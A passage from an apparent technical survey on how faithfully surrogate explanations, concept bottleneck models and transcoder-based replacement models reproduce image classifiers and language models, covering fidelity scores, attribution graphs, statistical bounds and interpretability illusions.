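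Shuffling should move each image's whole list of labels to another image, which preserves how often concepts occur and which ones occur together. If the surrogate uses the labels directly, it can beat the floor on new images only by luck. If a method first trains a detector for each concept on the network's features, the labels have to be shuffled before that training. The detectors then learn more or less arbitrary directions, and if fidelity barely drops, the concept names contributed almost nothing to the original score.

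Yes-or-no values reduce leakage but may not eliminate it. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage, though weaker, even in binary concepts. For example, if a detector wrongly reports a crest in every photograph of one crestless species, a surrogate fitted to those values can use the mistake to recognise the species. Parisini and colleagues' binary models avoid this because their final stage is trained on the true concept labels, not the detector's outputs. Human annotations, as in ELUDE, also prevent the network from passing information through the concept values.

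### What yes-or-no values throw away

The main objection to the binary control is that it also removes information that the model really uses. A network may respond differently to a faint red patch and a bright red wing, and both differences are about redness. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, notes that models with binary concepts often lose accuracy because they discard what the probabilities carry. In Park's own experiments the loss was small:

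| Dataset | Number of concepts | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with yes-or-no values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 892 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

Differences in the concept lists probably explain most of the contrast with the 60-point gap on PartImageNet. Park's datasets have more concepts than classes, except for the bird dataset, where the cleaned labels give each species a unique list. The 40 parts in PartImageNet leave many classes indistinguishable, so training for accuracy strongly favors encoding the missing information in the numerical values.

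Switching to yes-or-no values can therefore lower fidelity by removing at least three kinds of information: the degree to which a concept is present, the model's uncertainty about it, and unrelated information about the label. Only the third is leakage, so the drop in fidelity doesn't directly measure leakage. ELUDE's low score on the bird bottleneck model could have any of the same causes, and annotation errors could also contribute.

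Finer labels could help separate these causes. If people graded each wing as "not red", "faintly red" or "bright red", and these grades restored most of the lost fidelity, the model was probably using the degree of redness. If they restored little, uncertainty or leakage would be more likely. Comparing the model's scores across species for wings of the same grade could then help distinguish those two. Consistent differences between species would point to leakage if the wings were equally red and the photographs equally clear.

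## Language models: how many next-word predictions a replacement model reproduces

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If we treat the most likely token as the class label, fidelity is the share of texts for which the surrogate and the model rank the same token first. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate for a small research model at the AI company Anthropic, and the two ranked the same token first in about half of cases.

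The concepts in this work are directions in the network's activations. A training method finds them, and people or language models then name them by looking at the texts that activate them most. Researchers call these concepts *features*, although for image classifiers the word usually means the raw numbers in a layer. The full set of features is the *dictionary*. An explanation therefore has two sizes, the average number of features active per token (L₀) and the number in the dictionary. The surrogate that matched half of the predictions had an average of 88 active features per token and a dictionary of 10 million.

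### From transcoder to replacement model

These language models, called transformers, keep a list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and update it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. An MLP has thousands of neurons, many of which are hard to interpret directly because they respond to several unrelated things.

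A *transcoder* is a wider network that learns to give the same output as an MLP from the same input, with few units active at a time. It works in three steps:

1. For each feature, an encoder measures how far the residual stream points in that feature's direction.
2. A threshold sets weak values to zero, so only a few features stay active.
3. Each active feature adds its own output direction, multiplied by its value, and the total is the estimate of the MLP's output.

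A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder uses the MLP's input to predict the MLP's output. The transcoder can therefore replace part of the network's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ,

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

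ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, W_ℓ contains the encoder directions, JumpReLU is the threshold step, and a_ℓ is the list of feature values. D_{k→ℓ} contains the directions that the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where y_ℓ is the true MLP output, dᵢ combines all the output directions of feature i, and λ and c are settings. The first sum covers all layers and the second covers all features. The tanh function is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. Neither sum refers to the model's final prediction.

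The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP output. Attention still runs as usual, and the features do not explain how it works, so the replacement model is only partly readable.

### Half of the top predictions

Ameisen and colleagues tested random passages from the Pile, a public collection of texts, excluding its books. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to remove "boring" ones. They trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer research model. The share of matching predictions rose with dictionary size, reaching 50% for the largest. Cross-layer transcoders matched more predictions than separate transcoders for each layer.

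The original model predicted every test token correctly, so the replacement model's accuracy on them is also 50%. Always predicting the same token would score close to zero, because the passages continue with many different tokens. The original model with its MLPs deleted would be a more demanding baseline, because the attention steps may predict some tokens without the features.

The 50% figure is for the research model, not for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger commercial model in the same study. Haiku's largest dictionary had 30 million features, with 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, so its match rate may well have been lower.

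The replacement model misses half of the predictions even though its error is only 11.5%, because errors compound from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, errors in earlier layers change the residual stream, so features in later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. The research model has 17 MLPs, and a serious error in any of them can change the prediction.

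The choice of test tokens also affects the percentage. Ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the end of a long word. Suppose 60% of tokens are easy, and a surrogate matches the model's prediction on 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall fidelity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, even though it fails on half of the harder tokens. The filter used by Ameisen and colleagues removes most of this effect. But it also removes tokens that the model got wrong, and the model's top choices for those are often nearly tied, so a small error can reorder them. The match on unfiltered text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

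Testing one token at a time also hides what would happen over a long answer. In the test, the surrogate receives the original text up to the token it has to predict. If it wrote a whole answer, each of its own tokens would become part of its input. If every token matched independently with probability m, an answer of n tokens would match completely with probability mⁿ:

| Match per token | Whole answer of 10 tokens | Whole answer of 100 tokens |
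|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real mismatches cluster on difficult tokens, so complete matches should be more common than this. A different token also doesn't always change the meaning, as when "big" replaces "large". But one changed digit or a missing "not" can reverse an answer, and after any mismatch the two models continue from different texts.

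### Matching one prompt exactly

To study how the original model handles a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*, whose output on that prompt is identical to the original's. They first run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They also record the scaling factors from its normalisation steps. The local replacement model uses these recorded values instead of calculating its own. At every layer and token, it also adds an *error term* to the transcoder's estimate:

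ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The match is exact by construction. The first MLP's replacement receives the original input, and the error term corrects its output. The next layer therefore also receives its original input, and so on up to the prediction. A dictionary with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, so the 100% match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

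ELUDE's hidden dimensions also account for what the named concepts miss, but their rank is limited and ELUDE uses the same ones for all images. Error terms have no rank limit and must be recomputed for each prompt.

The local model makes contributions easy to trace because, with the attention patterns fixed, each feature's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, with arrows leading from the prompt through the active features to the predicted token. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious code. The local model reproduced the refusal exactly, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the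 graph could not show what had led to it.

Holding the attention patterns fixed hides other steps. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why attention selected that word.

The exact match also applies only to the unchanged prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations of both models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over the following layers.

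*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a way to avoid error terms. Transcoders added to a base model represent how it differs from a version trained for reasoning. The combined model generates the response to be explained, so the explanation needs no correction to match the reasoning model's output. But the explanation applies to the reasoning model only as far as the two models behave alike, so the match between them still has to be measured.

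### Scoring what the error terms carry

Since the local model always matches the original model, Ameisen and colleagues use two other scores to measure how much of its output comes from features. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the prediction that can be traced back to the prompt instead of to an error term.

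To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every contribution and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on.

Suppose a predicted token gets 80% of its input from feature 2, feature 2 gets 80% from feature 1, and feature 1 gets 80% from a word in the prompt. Error terms supply the remaining 20% in each case. Completeness is 80%, because every node gets that share of its input from features or tokens. But the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%. With one feature instead of two, completeness would still be 80%, but the replacement score would rise to 64%.

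Ameisen and colleagues give an example for a prompt whose next word is "telephone", with 10 million features in each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large difference in the second column could come mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps a share of influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual figures. This check is rough because it combines data from two prompts.

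Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the steps the original model takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model amplifies the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents it. A method can therefore raise its replacement score by using shortcuts that the original model doesn't take.

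The scores also depend on how much of the graph a reader sees. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as error terms. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is a trade-off curve like those for image classifiers, but for a single token. The default setting keeps 55 nodes, more than the 32 concepts that *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* recommends as a limit for an image classifier.

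Other groups have since built attribution graphs for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama dictionary has about a million features, with 65,536 in each of 16 layers.

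These scores are higher than those in the "telephone" example, although the *CLT-Forge* transcoders reproduce only 70–80% of the variation in the MLP outputs. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison does not show which dictionary is better. Even within one study, the scores depend on the input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated them for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using features that describe a whole turn instead of a single token. Both scores were higher for longer conversations, possibly because these spread the computation over more features, but the paper does not test this.

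Neither score measures how many outputs match. Because the scores use absolute values, two error terms that cancel each other still count in full, and a small error term counts for little even if it changes the predicted word when the top candidates are close.

### Sparse neurons compared with transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, make the same distinction. They use *reconstruction* for how closely a substitute reproduces the MLP's output, and *replacement* for how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when the substitute replaces the MLP. They class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. They measure replacement by top-token matches and by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. Their main comparison uses KL divergence.

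One alternative to a transcoder is the original MLP with most of its neurons switched off. For each token, this substitute keeps the most active neurons, typically about 50, and sets the rest to zero. A neuron's positive and negative values count as two separate features. Without further changes, the substitute's error on the MLP outputs of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, was larger than if it had always given the average output.

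Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. If D contains the neurons' output directions and a their values, the corrected output is

W(Da) = (WD)a

so the map W changes the direction in which each neuron writes but adds no new features. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders with similar numbers of active features, although the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence.

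The neurons therefore gave predictions closer to the original's while reproducing the MLP outputs less accurately. This is possible because later layers ignore some directions in those outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would show how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves. The KL result also does not show which replacement matches the original's top token more often, since a replacement can rank that token first but give it a very different probability than the original does.

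Replacement models that predicted better did not always use better concepts. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mixed more topics. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers chose the feature or neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

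The study also shows how misleading the size of a dictionary can be. Many transcoder features turned out to be near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. The table covers transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer, measured two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model:

| Model | Active features per token | Near copies, share of dictionary | Near copies, share of all activations |
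|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 47 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Much of the rest of the dictionary depends on the random values that training starts from. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the 4B model, changing only those values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close counterpart in the other transcoder. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if each neuron is counted twice, once for each sign.

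The near copies also accounted for almost all of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP in how it responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 means identical responses up to a constant factor, the whole transcoder and the near copies alone each scored about 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05. The other features may still describe real concepts, as the two-word phrases suggest, but they do little to reproduce this part of the layer's behaviour.

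### Replacing features with their descriptions

None of these measures tests whether the descriptions given to features are accurate. A replacement model runs on the features' numerical values, so it would make the same predictions even if every description were wrong. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested the descriptions by making the model depend on them.

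They first replaced one MLP in a language model with a transcoder, then had a language model write a description of each transcoder feature. Another language model read the descriptions and the text and estimated how active each feature should be. These estimates replaced the encoder's values.

The measure was the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. The resulting loss was statistically similar to the loss when the transcoder's output was set to zero. The descriptions therefore recovered almost nothing of what the MLP contributed, even though only one layer had changed.

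This test is difficult because few features are active at once. If 50 of 30,000 features should be active and the estimates wrongly activate 1% of the others, about 300 false activations will outnumber the 50 real ones. A description can therefore be good enough for a person to recognise the texts that typically activate a feature but too vague to replace the feature in the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that descriptions need to be much more detailed.

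## What a high score can and cannot certify

A high fidelity score on fresh inputs is statistical evidence that the surrogate disagrees with the model on at most a certain fraction of new inputs from the same distribution. Because the score only counts matching outputs, it cannot establish that the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the model, that the surrogate deserves trust, or that the model is interpretable because little remains unexplained, though people often infer these things from it.

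### A bound on disagreement

Let ε be the true share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model disagree. If a researcher draws n test inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/n

ELUDE's test set has 3,947 photographs. If a surrogate matched the model on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate would be 3/3,947, or about 0.08%. A surrogate with a higher disagreement rate would have less than a 5% chance of matching the model on every photograph. If there are any mismatches, the ordinary margin of error for a proportion gives the bound.

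The surrogate must be chosen without using the test inputs. If someone tries 100 surrogates on the same photographs and reports one that made no mismatches, any of the 100 could have matched by chance. Allowing for this raises the bound from 0.08% to about 0.19%.

Local explanations need far more data to audit, because each one covers only a small region of inputs. If a region contains one input in 10,000, a random test set of 3,947 will probably contain no inputs from it. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), the size of these regions is the main factor in how much data an auditor needs, and passing such an audit is not enough to make an explainer trustworthy.

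### Rare behaviour and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a model behaves unusually on one input in a million, and the surrogate matches it on every input except those. The surrogate's fidelity is then 99.9999%. A test set of 3,947 inputs has a 0.4% chance of including an unusual case, and a researcher would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. A service that handles ten million requests a day would receive about ten of these inputs. The 0.08% bound allows about 760 disagreements per million inputs and doesn't limit how serious they are.

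Researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests instead of running ever larger ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query leads a language model to a particular behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. But the method requires someone to specify the behaviour first, and it forecasts the model's behaviour without testing whether a surrogate reproduces it.

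A change of distribution similarly weakens the guarantee. If no input becomes more than w times as common as before, the disagreement rate can rise to at most w × ε. With ε at 0.08% and w at 100, this limit is about 8%. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred in the old one, the test gives no bound.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how much such a change can reduce agreement. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets and tested them on predicting the right closing bracket. They simplified one attention layer by keeping only a few directions in the numbers that determine what it attends to. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original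 was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification apparently kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that mattered on unfamiliar sequences.

Another simplification, which put all of the layer's attention on a single token, made the model look better than it was. The simplified model matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

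Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to predict Java code. When they simplified attention, the match was worse on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying a single attention head lowered the match to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, so some shifts are harmless. Testing on shifted data is worthwhile, but a good result covers only the shifts tested.

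### "It gives the same outputs, so it uses the same reasons"

This inference assumes that two functions with the same outputs must rely on the same properties of the input. Two correlated concepts are enough to refute it. Suppose every probe photograph contains both a bed and a pillow or neither, and the model outputs "bedroom" exactly when there is a bed. The surrogate outputs "bedroom" when this score is above zero:

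score = a × bed + b × pillow − 0.5

Bed and pillow always have the same value, so only the sum a + b affects the score. The four surrogates below all have a + b = 2:

| Weights (bed, pillow) | Both present | Neither | Bed only | Pillow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | bedroom | other | bedroom | other |
| 0, 2 | bedroom | other | other | bedroom |
| 1, 1 | bedroom | other | bedroom | bedroom |
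| 5, −3 | bedroom | other | bedroom | other |

All four surrogates have a fidelity of 100%, because the probe dataset contains only the cases in the second and third columns. Yet one ignores beds and another counts pillows as evidence against "bedroom". A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, like ELUDE's, would rule out the last surrogate, whose weights add up to 8. It would not distinguish among the other three, because each has weights that add up to 2.

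Real concepts are rarely correlated this perfectly. But the bed rule and the pillow rule can differ in fidelity by at most the share of photographs that contain only one of the two objects. If that share is 1%, choosing the wrong object lowers fidelity by at most one percentage point.

US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a fitted model could use race to reproduce the scores of a program that uses only age and criminal history. An explanation that closely reproduces a model's outputs can also hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute.

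Explanations of one image classifier can also differ widely. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each class across their six combinations of output matching and concept encoding. Two explanations typically had only one of their ten concepts in common for the models with 16 and 365 classes, and two for the indoor–outdoor model. With yes-or-no concepts, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the model's scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the label.

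Two random lists of ten from the 309 concepts would share about 0.3 concepts on average, so the overlap was only slightly better than chance. However, the six explanations did not match the model equally well, and Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each encoding, which probably reduced the overlap. The result is strong evidence that the choice of objective changes the stated reasons, but weaker evidence that equally faithful explanations disagree this much.

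### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the model recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested whether this is plausible by training linear detectors for the concepts on a network's features. It scored the detectors by normalised average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks images with the concept above those without it, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

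| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The researchers also looked at the five most important concepts in Interpretable Basis Decomposition's explanations of ten random scenes. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, with scores from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. The paper argues that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn.

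That requirement is too strict, because a model can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any single cue, even though the model uses all five. Still, a concept that the features barely encode is unlikely to be one of the model's reasons, and the bird concepts, with a median of 2.3%, are close to that.

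### Language models that agree on answers

Researchers who cannot inspect the internals of a commercial language model sometimes study an open model instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings about the open model also hold for the commercial one. It compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages.

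Their *prediction fidelity* compares two models' log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by that of "false". *Attribution fidelity* compares how much the log-odds change when the researchers delete one sentence from the prompt. Both are squared correlations (r²), not shares of matching outputs. The table gives medians over pairs of models:

| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
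|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models agree more on answers than on reasons, and deleting single words instead of sentences widened the gap (0.719 for answers, 0.168 for reasons). But much of the agreement on answers comes from the models giving high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. Within each group of questions the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more the models agree on answers. Still, agreement on reasons was moderate at best in every row. Repeated measurements of the same attributions gave an r² of at least 0.913, so noise explains little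 of the disagreement.

Models with similar internals did not necessarily have similar reasons for their outputs either. The open models had very similar attention patterns (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's response to deleted sentences (0.002). Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity (how closely the models' internals match) implies attribution fidelity.

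This test was harder than usual because these open models were trained independently, whereas a surrogate is usually fitted to its target. They were useful stand-ins in some cases. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, it was also the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining questions.

### What interventions can add

A researcher can test whether a model relies on beds or pillows by editing the pillow out of a photograph and running the model again. If the output stays "bedroom", the surrogate that uses only pillows is wrong. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* suggests using image generators to make pairs of photographs with and without a concept. The edit should change nothing else, but this is difficult because removing a bed also changes the shadows and the visible floor.

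Researchers can also compare explanations of the surrogate with explanations of the model. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation measures lists two ways to do this. One is to measure the overlap between the two sets of most important features. The other is to compare the small input changes that alter each one's output. Both are more informative than checking whether the outputs match, but the first depends on the method used to rank the features.

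Interventions can show which inputs matter without showing how the network combines them. For example, a network could compute the XOR of two inputs as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same output for every input, so even complete fidelity cannot show which one the network uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then tested every *circuit*, meaning every subset of the network that connects inputs to outputs. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error. They also copied neuron values from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. Two different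 algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the model, so several can be acceptable at once. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens when a pillow disappears, but it does not show that the surrogate and the model reason in the same way.

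The distinction matters when people use a replacement model to check a language model for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a proxy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the proxy, one may still exist in the proxy or in the original. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) raises a related problem, that a circuit-level claim about a model can change when researchers make different but equally defensible analysis choices. The paper acknowledges the strong objection that circuits that look different may do the same computation, which would make the disagreement less serious.

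### "It is 90% faithful, so it can be trusted"

Rudin objects that when a tenth of the explanations are wrong, users cannot tell which ones. People who cannot trust the explanations have no grounds to trust the black box either, so Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions.

The recommendation assumes that readable models are accurate enough. Rudin argues that they usually are when the data are tables of meaningful features. A list of three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and readable results helped the team find and fix problems in the data. The assumption is less likely to hold for photographs. In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, even the best concept bottleneck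 model made more errors than an ordinary network.

Users who can run both the surrogate and the model on an input can detect some wrong explanations by checking whether the outputs match, and software can withhold the explanation when they don't. But this check misses cases where the outputs match for the wrong reason. Suppose a surrogate captures the model's rule on 80 of 100 inputs and guesses between two labels on the other 20. If half the guesses match, the outputs agree on 90 inputs. Withholding the 10 mismatches leaves 90 explanations, of which 10, or about 11%, are still lucky guesses.

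A partial explanation can also specify in advance where it applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) proposes rules that apply only to inputs that meet their conditions. It distinguishes a rule's *coverage*, the share of inputs to which it applies, from its *precision*, the share of those inputs on which it correctly predicts the model's output. The method guarantees high precision with high probability but leaves some inputs unexplained.

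Suppose an explanation has 90% fidelity, matching the model's output on 90 of 100 inputs. It flags 20 inputs as doubtful, including nine of the ten mismatches. It matches the model on 79 of the 80 unflagged inputs, so its fidelity on these is 98.75%. A user can rely on that figure for the 80 and look for other evidence on the 20. If the flags were random, the explanation would still disagree with the model on about 10% of the unflagged inputs. Researchers therefore need to measure fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged inputs.

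Recent work also combines readable and unreadable models in one system. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes classifiers that answer some cases themselves and defer the rest to a black box. When such a tree answers, the tree itself is the explanation, which meets Rudin's demand for those inputs. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) lets models that predict from concepts abstain when their confidence is too low. In its example, the model estimates a 62% chance of melanoma and abstains because the required confidence is 90%. The paper warns that reaching the desired accuracy may require abstaining too often.

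A high average score is therefore not enough to justify trusting an explanation in a particular use. The researcher also needs to measure its fidelity on inputs from that use, on inputs that differ from them in plausible ways, and on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### "Few dimensions are left over, so the model is interpretable"

ELUDE compresses whatever the attributes miss into a few unlabelled dimensions, and people might call a model sufficiently interpretable because those dimensions are few. Ramaswamy and colleagues name this as a potential harm in their conclusion and stress that the unlabelled concepts are still very important.

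The inference fails because the number of dimensions does not limit their influence on the outputs. In an invented example, a model sorts chest x-rays into "urgent" and "routine", and the surrogate outputs "urgent" when this score is above zero:

score = 2 × opacity + 2 × fluid − 1 + h

Opacity and fluid are named findings, and h is the one hidden dimension. Out of 1,000 x-rays, 980 have h = 0, and for these the named findings are enough to predict the model's label. The other 20 have neither finding but have h = 3, which raises their score from −1 to 2 and changes their label from "routine" to "urgent".

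The attributes alone match 98% of the outputs, and adding one hidden dimension raises this to 100%. That dimension alone determines whether 20 patients are seen first. It might detect a sign of disease that is missing from the list of findings, or a harmless mark left by one type of scanner. The fidelity and the number of dimensions would be the same in either case.

ELUDE's published figures give a minimum for how often its hidden dimensions decide the output. Without them, the explanation can match at most 46.2% of the 16-class model's outputs, so when total fidelity exceeds 70%, at least 23.8 percentage points depend on them.

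| Model | Attributes only | With hidden dimensions | Share of matches that need the hidden dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 scene groups, 4 dimensions | 46.2% | over 70% | at least 34% |
| 16 scene groups, 8 dimensions | 46.2% | over 75% | at least 38% |
| Bird bottleneck model, 8 dimensions | 29.4% | over 80% | at least 63% |

For the bird model, eight unnamed numbers are therefore necessary for most of the outputs that the explanation gets right.

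A researcher can measure a hidden dimension's influence on the model itself, not only on the surrogate. Let u be the dimension's direction, scaled to length 1, f the image's features, and m the average of u·f over all images. Setting this part of the features to its average changes the model's score for class k by

−(w_k · u)(u · f − m)

where w_k contains the final layer's weights for that class. If the highest-scoring class changes, the label depended on that dimension. The researcher should also replace all the hidden dimensions together, because the individual directions are arbitrary mixtures. The images whose labels change show where the unexplained part matters, and people can then judge how serious those cases are.

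Researchers would also need to name the hidden dimensions and test the names on ordinary photographs before calling the remainder interpretable, because a dimension that has its highest values for castles can respond to something else in the middle of its range.

### Proofs about a model's behaviour

Formal proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers found that the models attend most to the largest number and copy it. The rule "output the largest number" is a surrogate for the model, so here the model's accuracy equals that surrogate's fidelity.

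There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work, and they assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The table gives averages for 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
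| Treats the model's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
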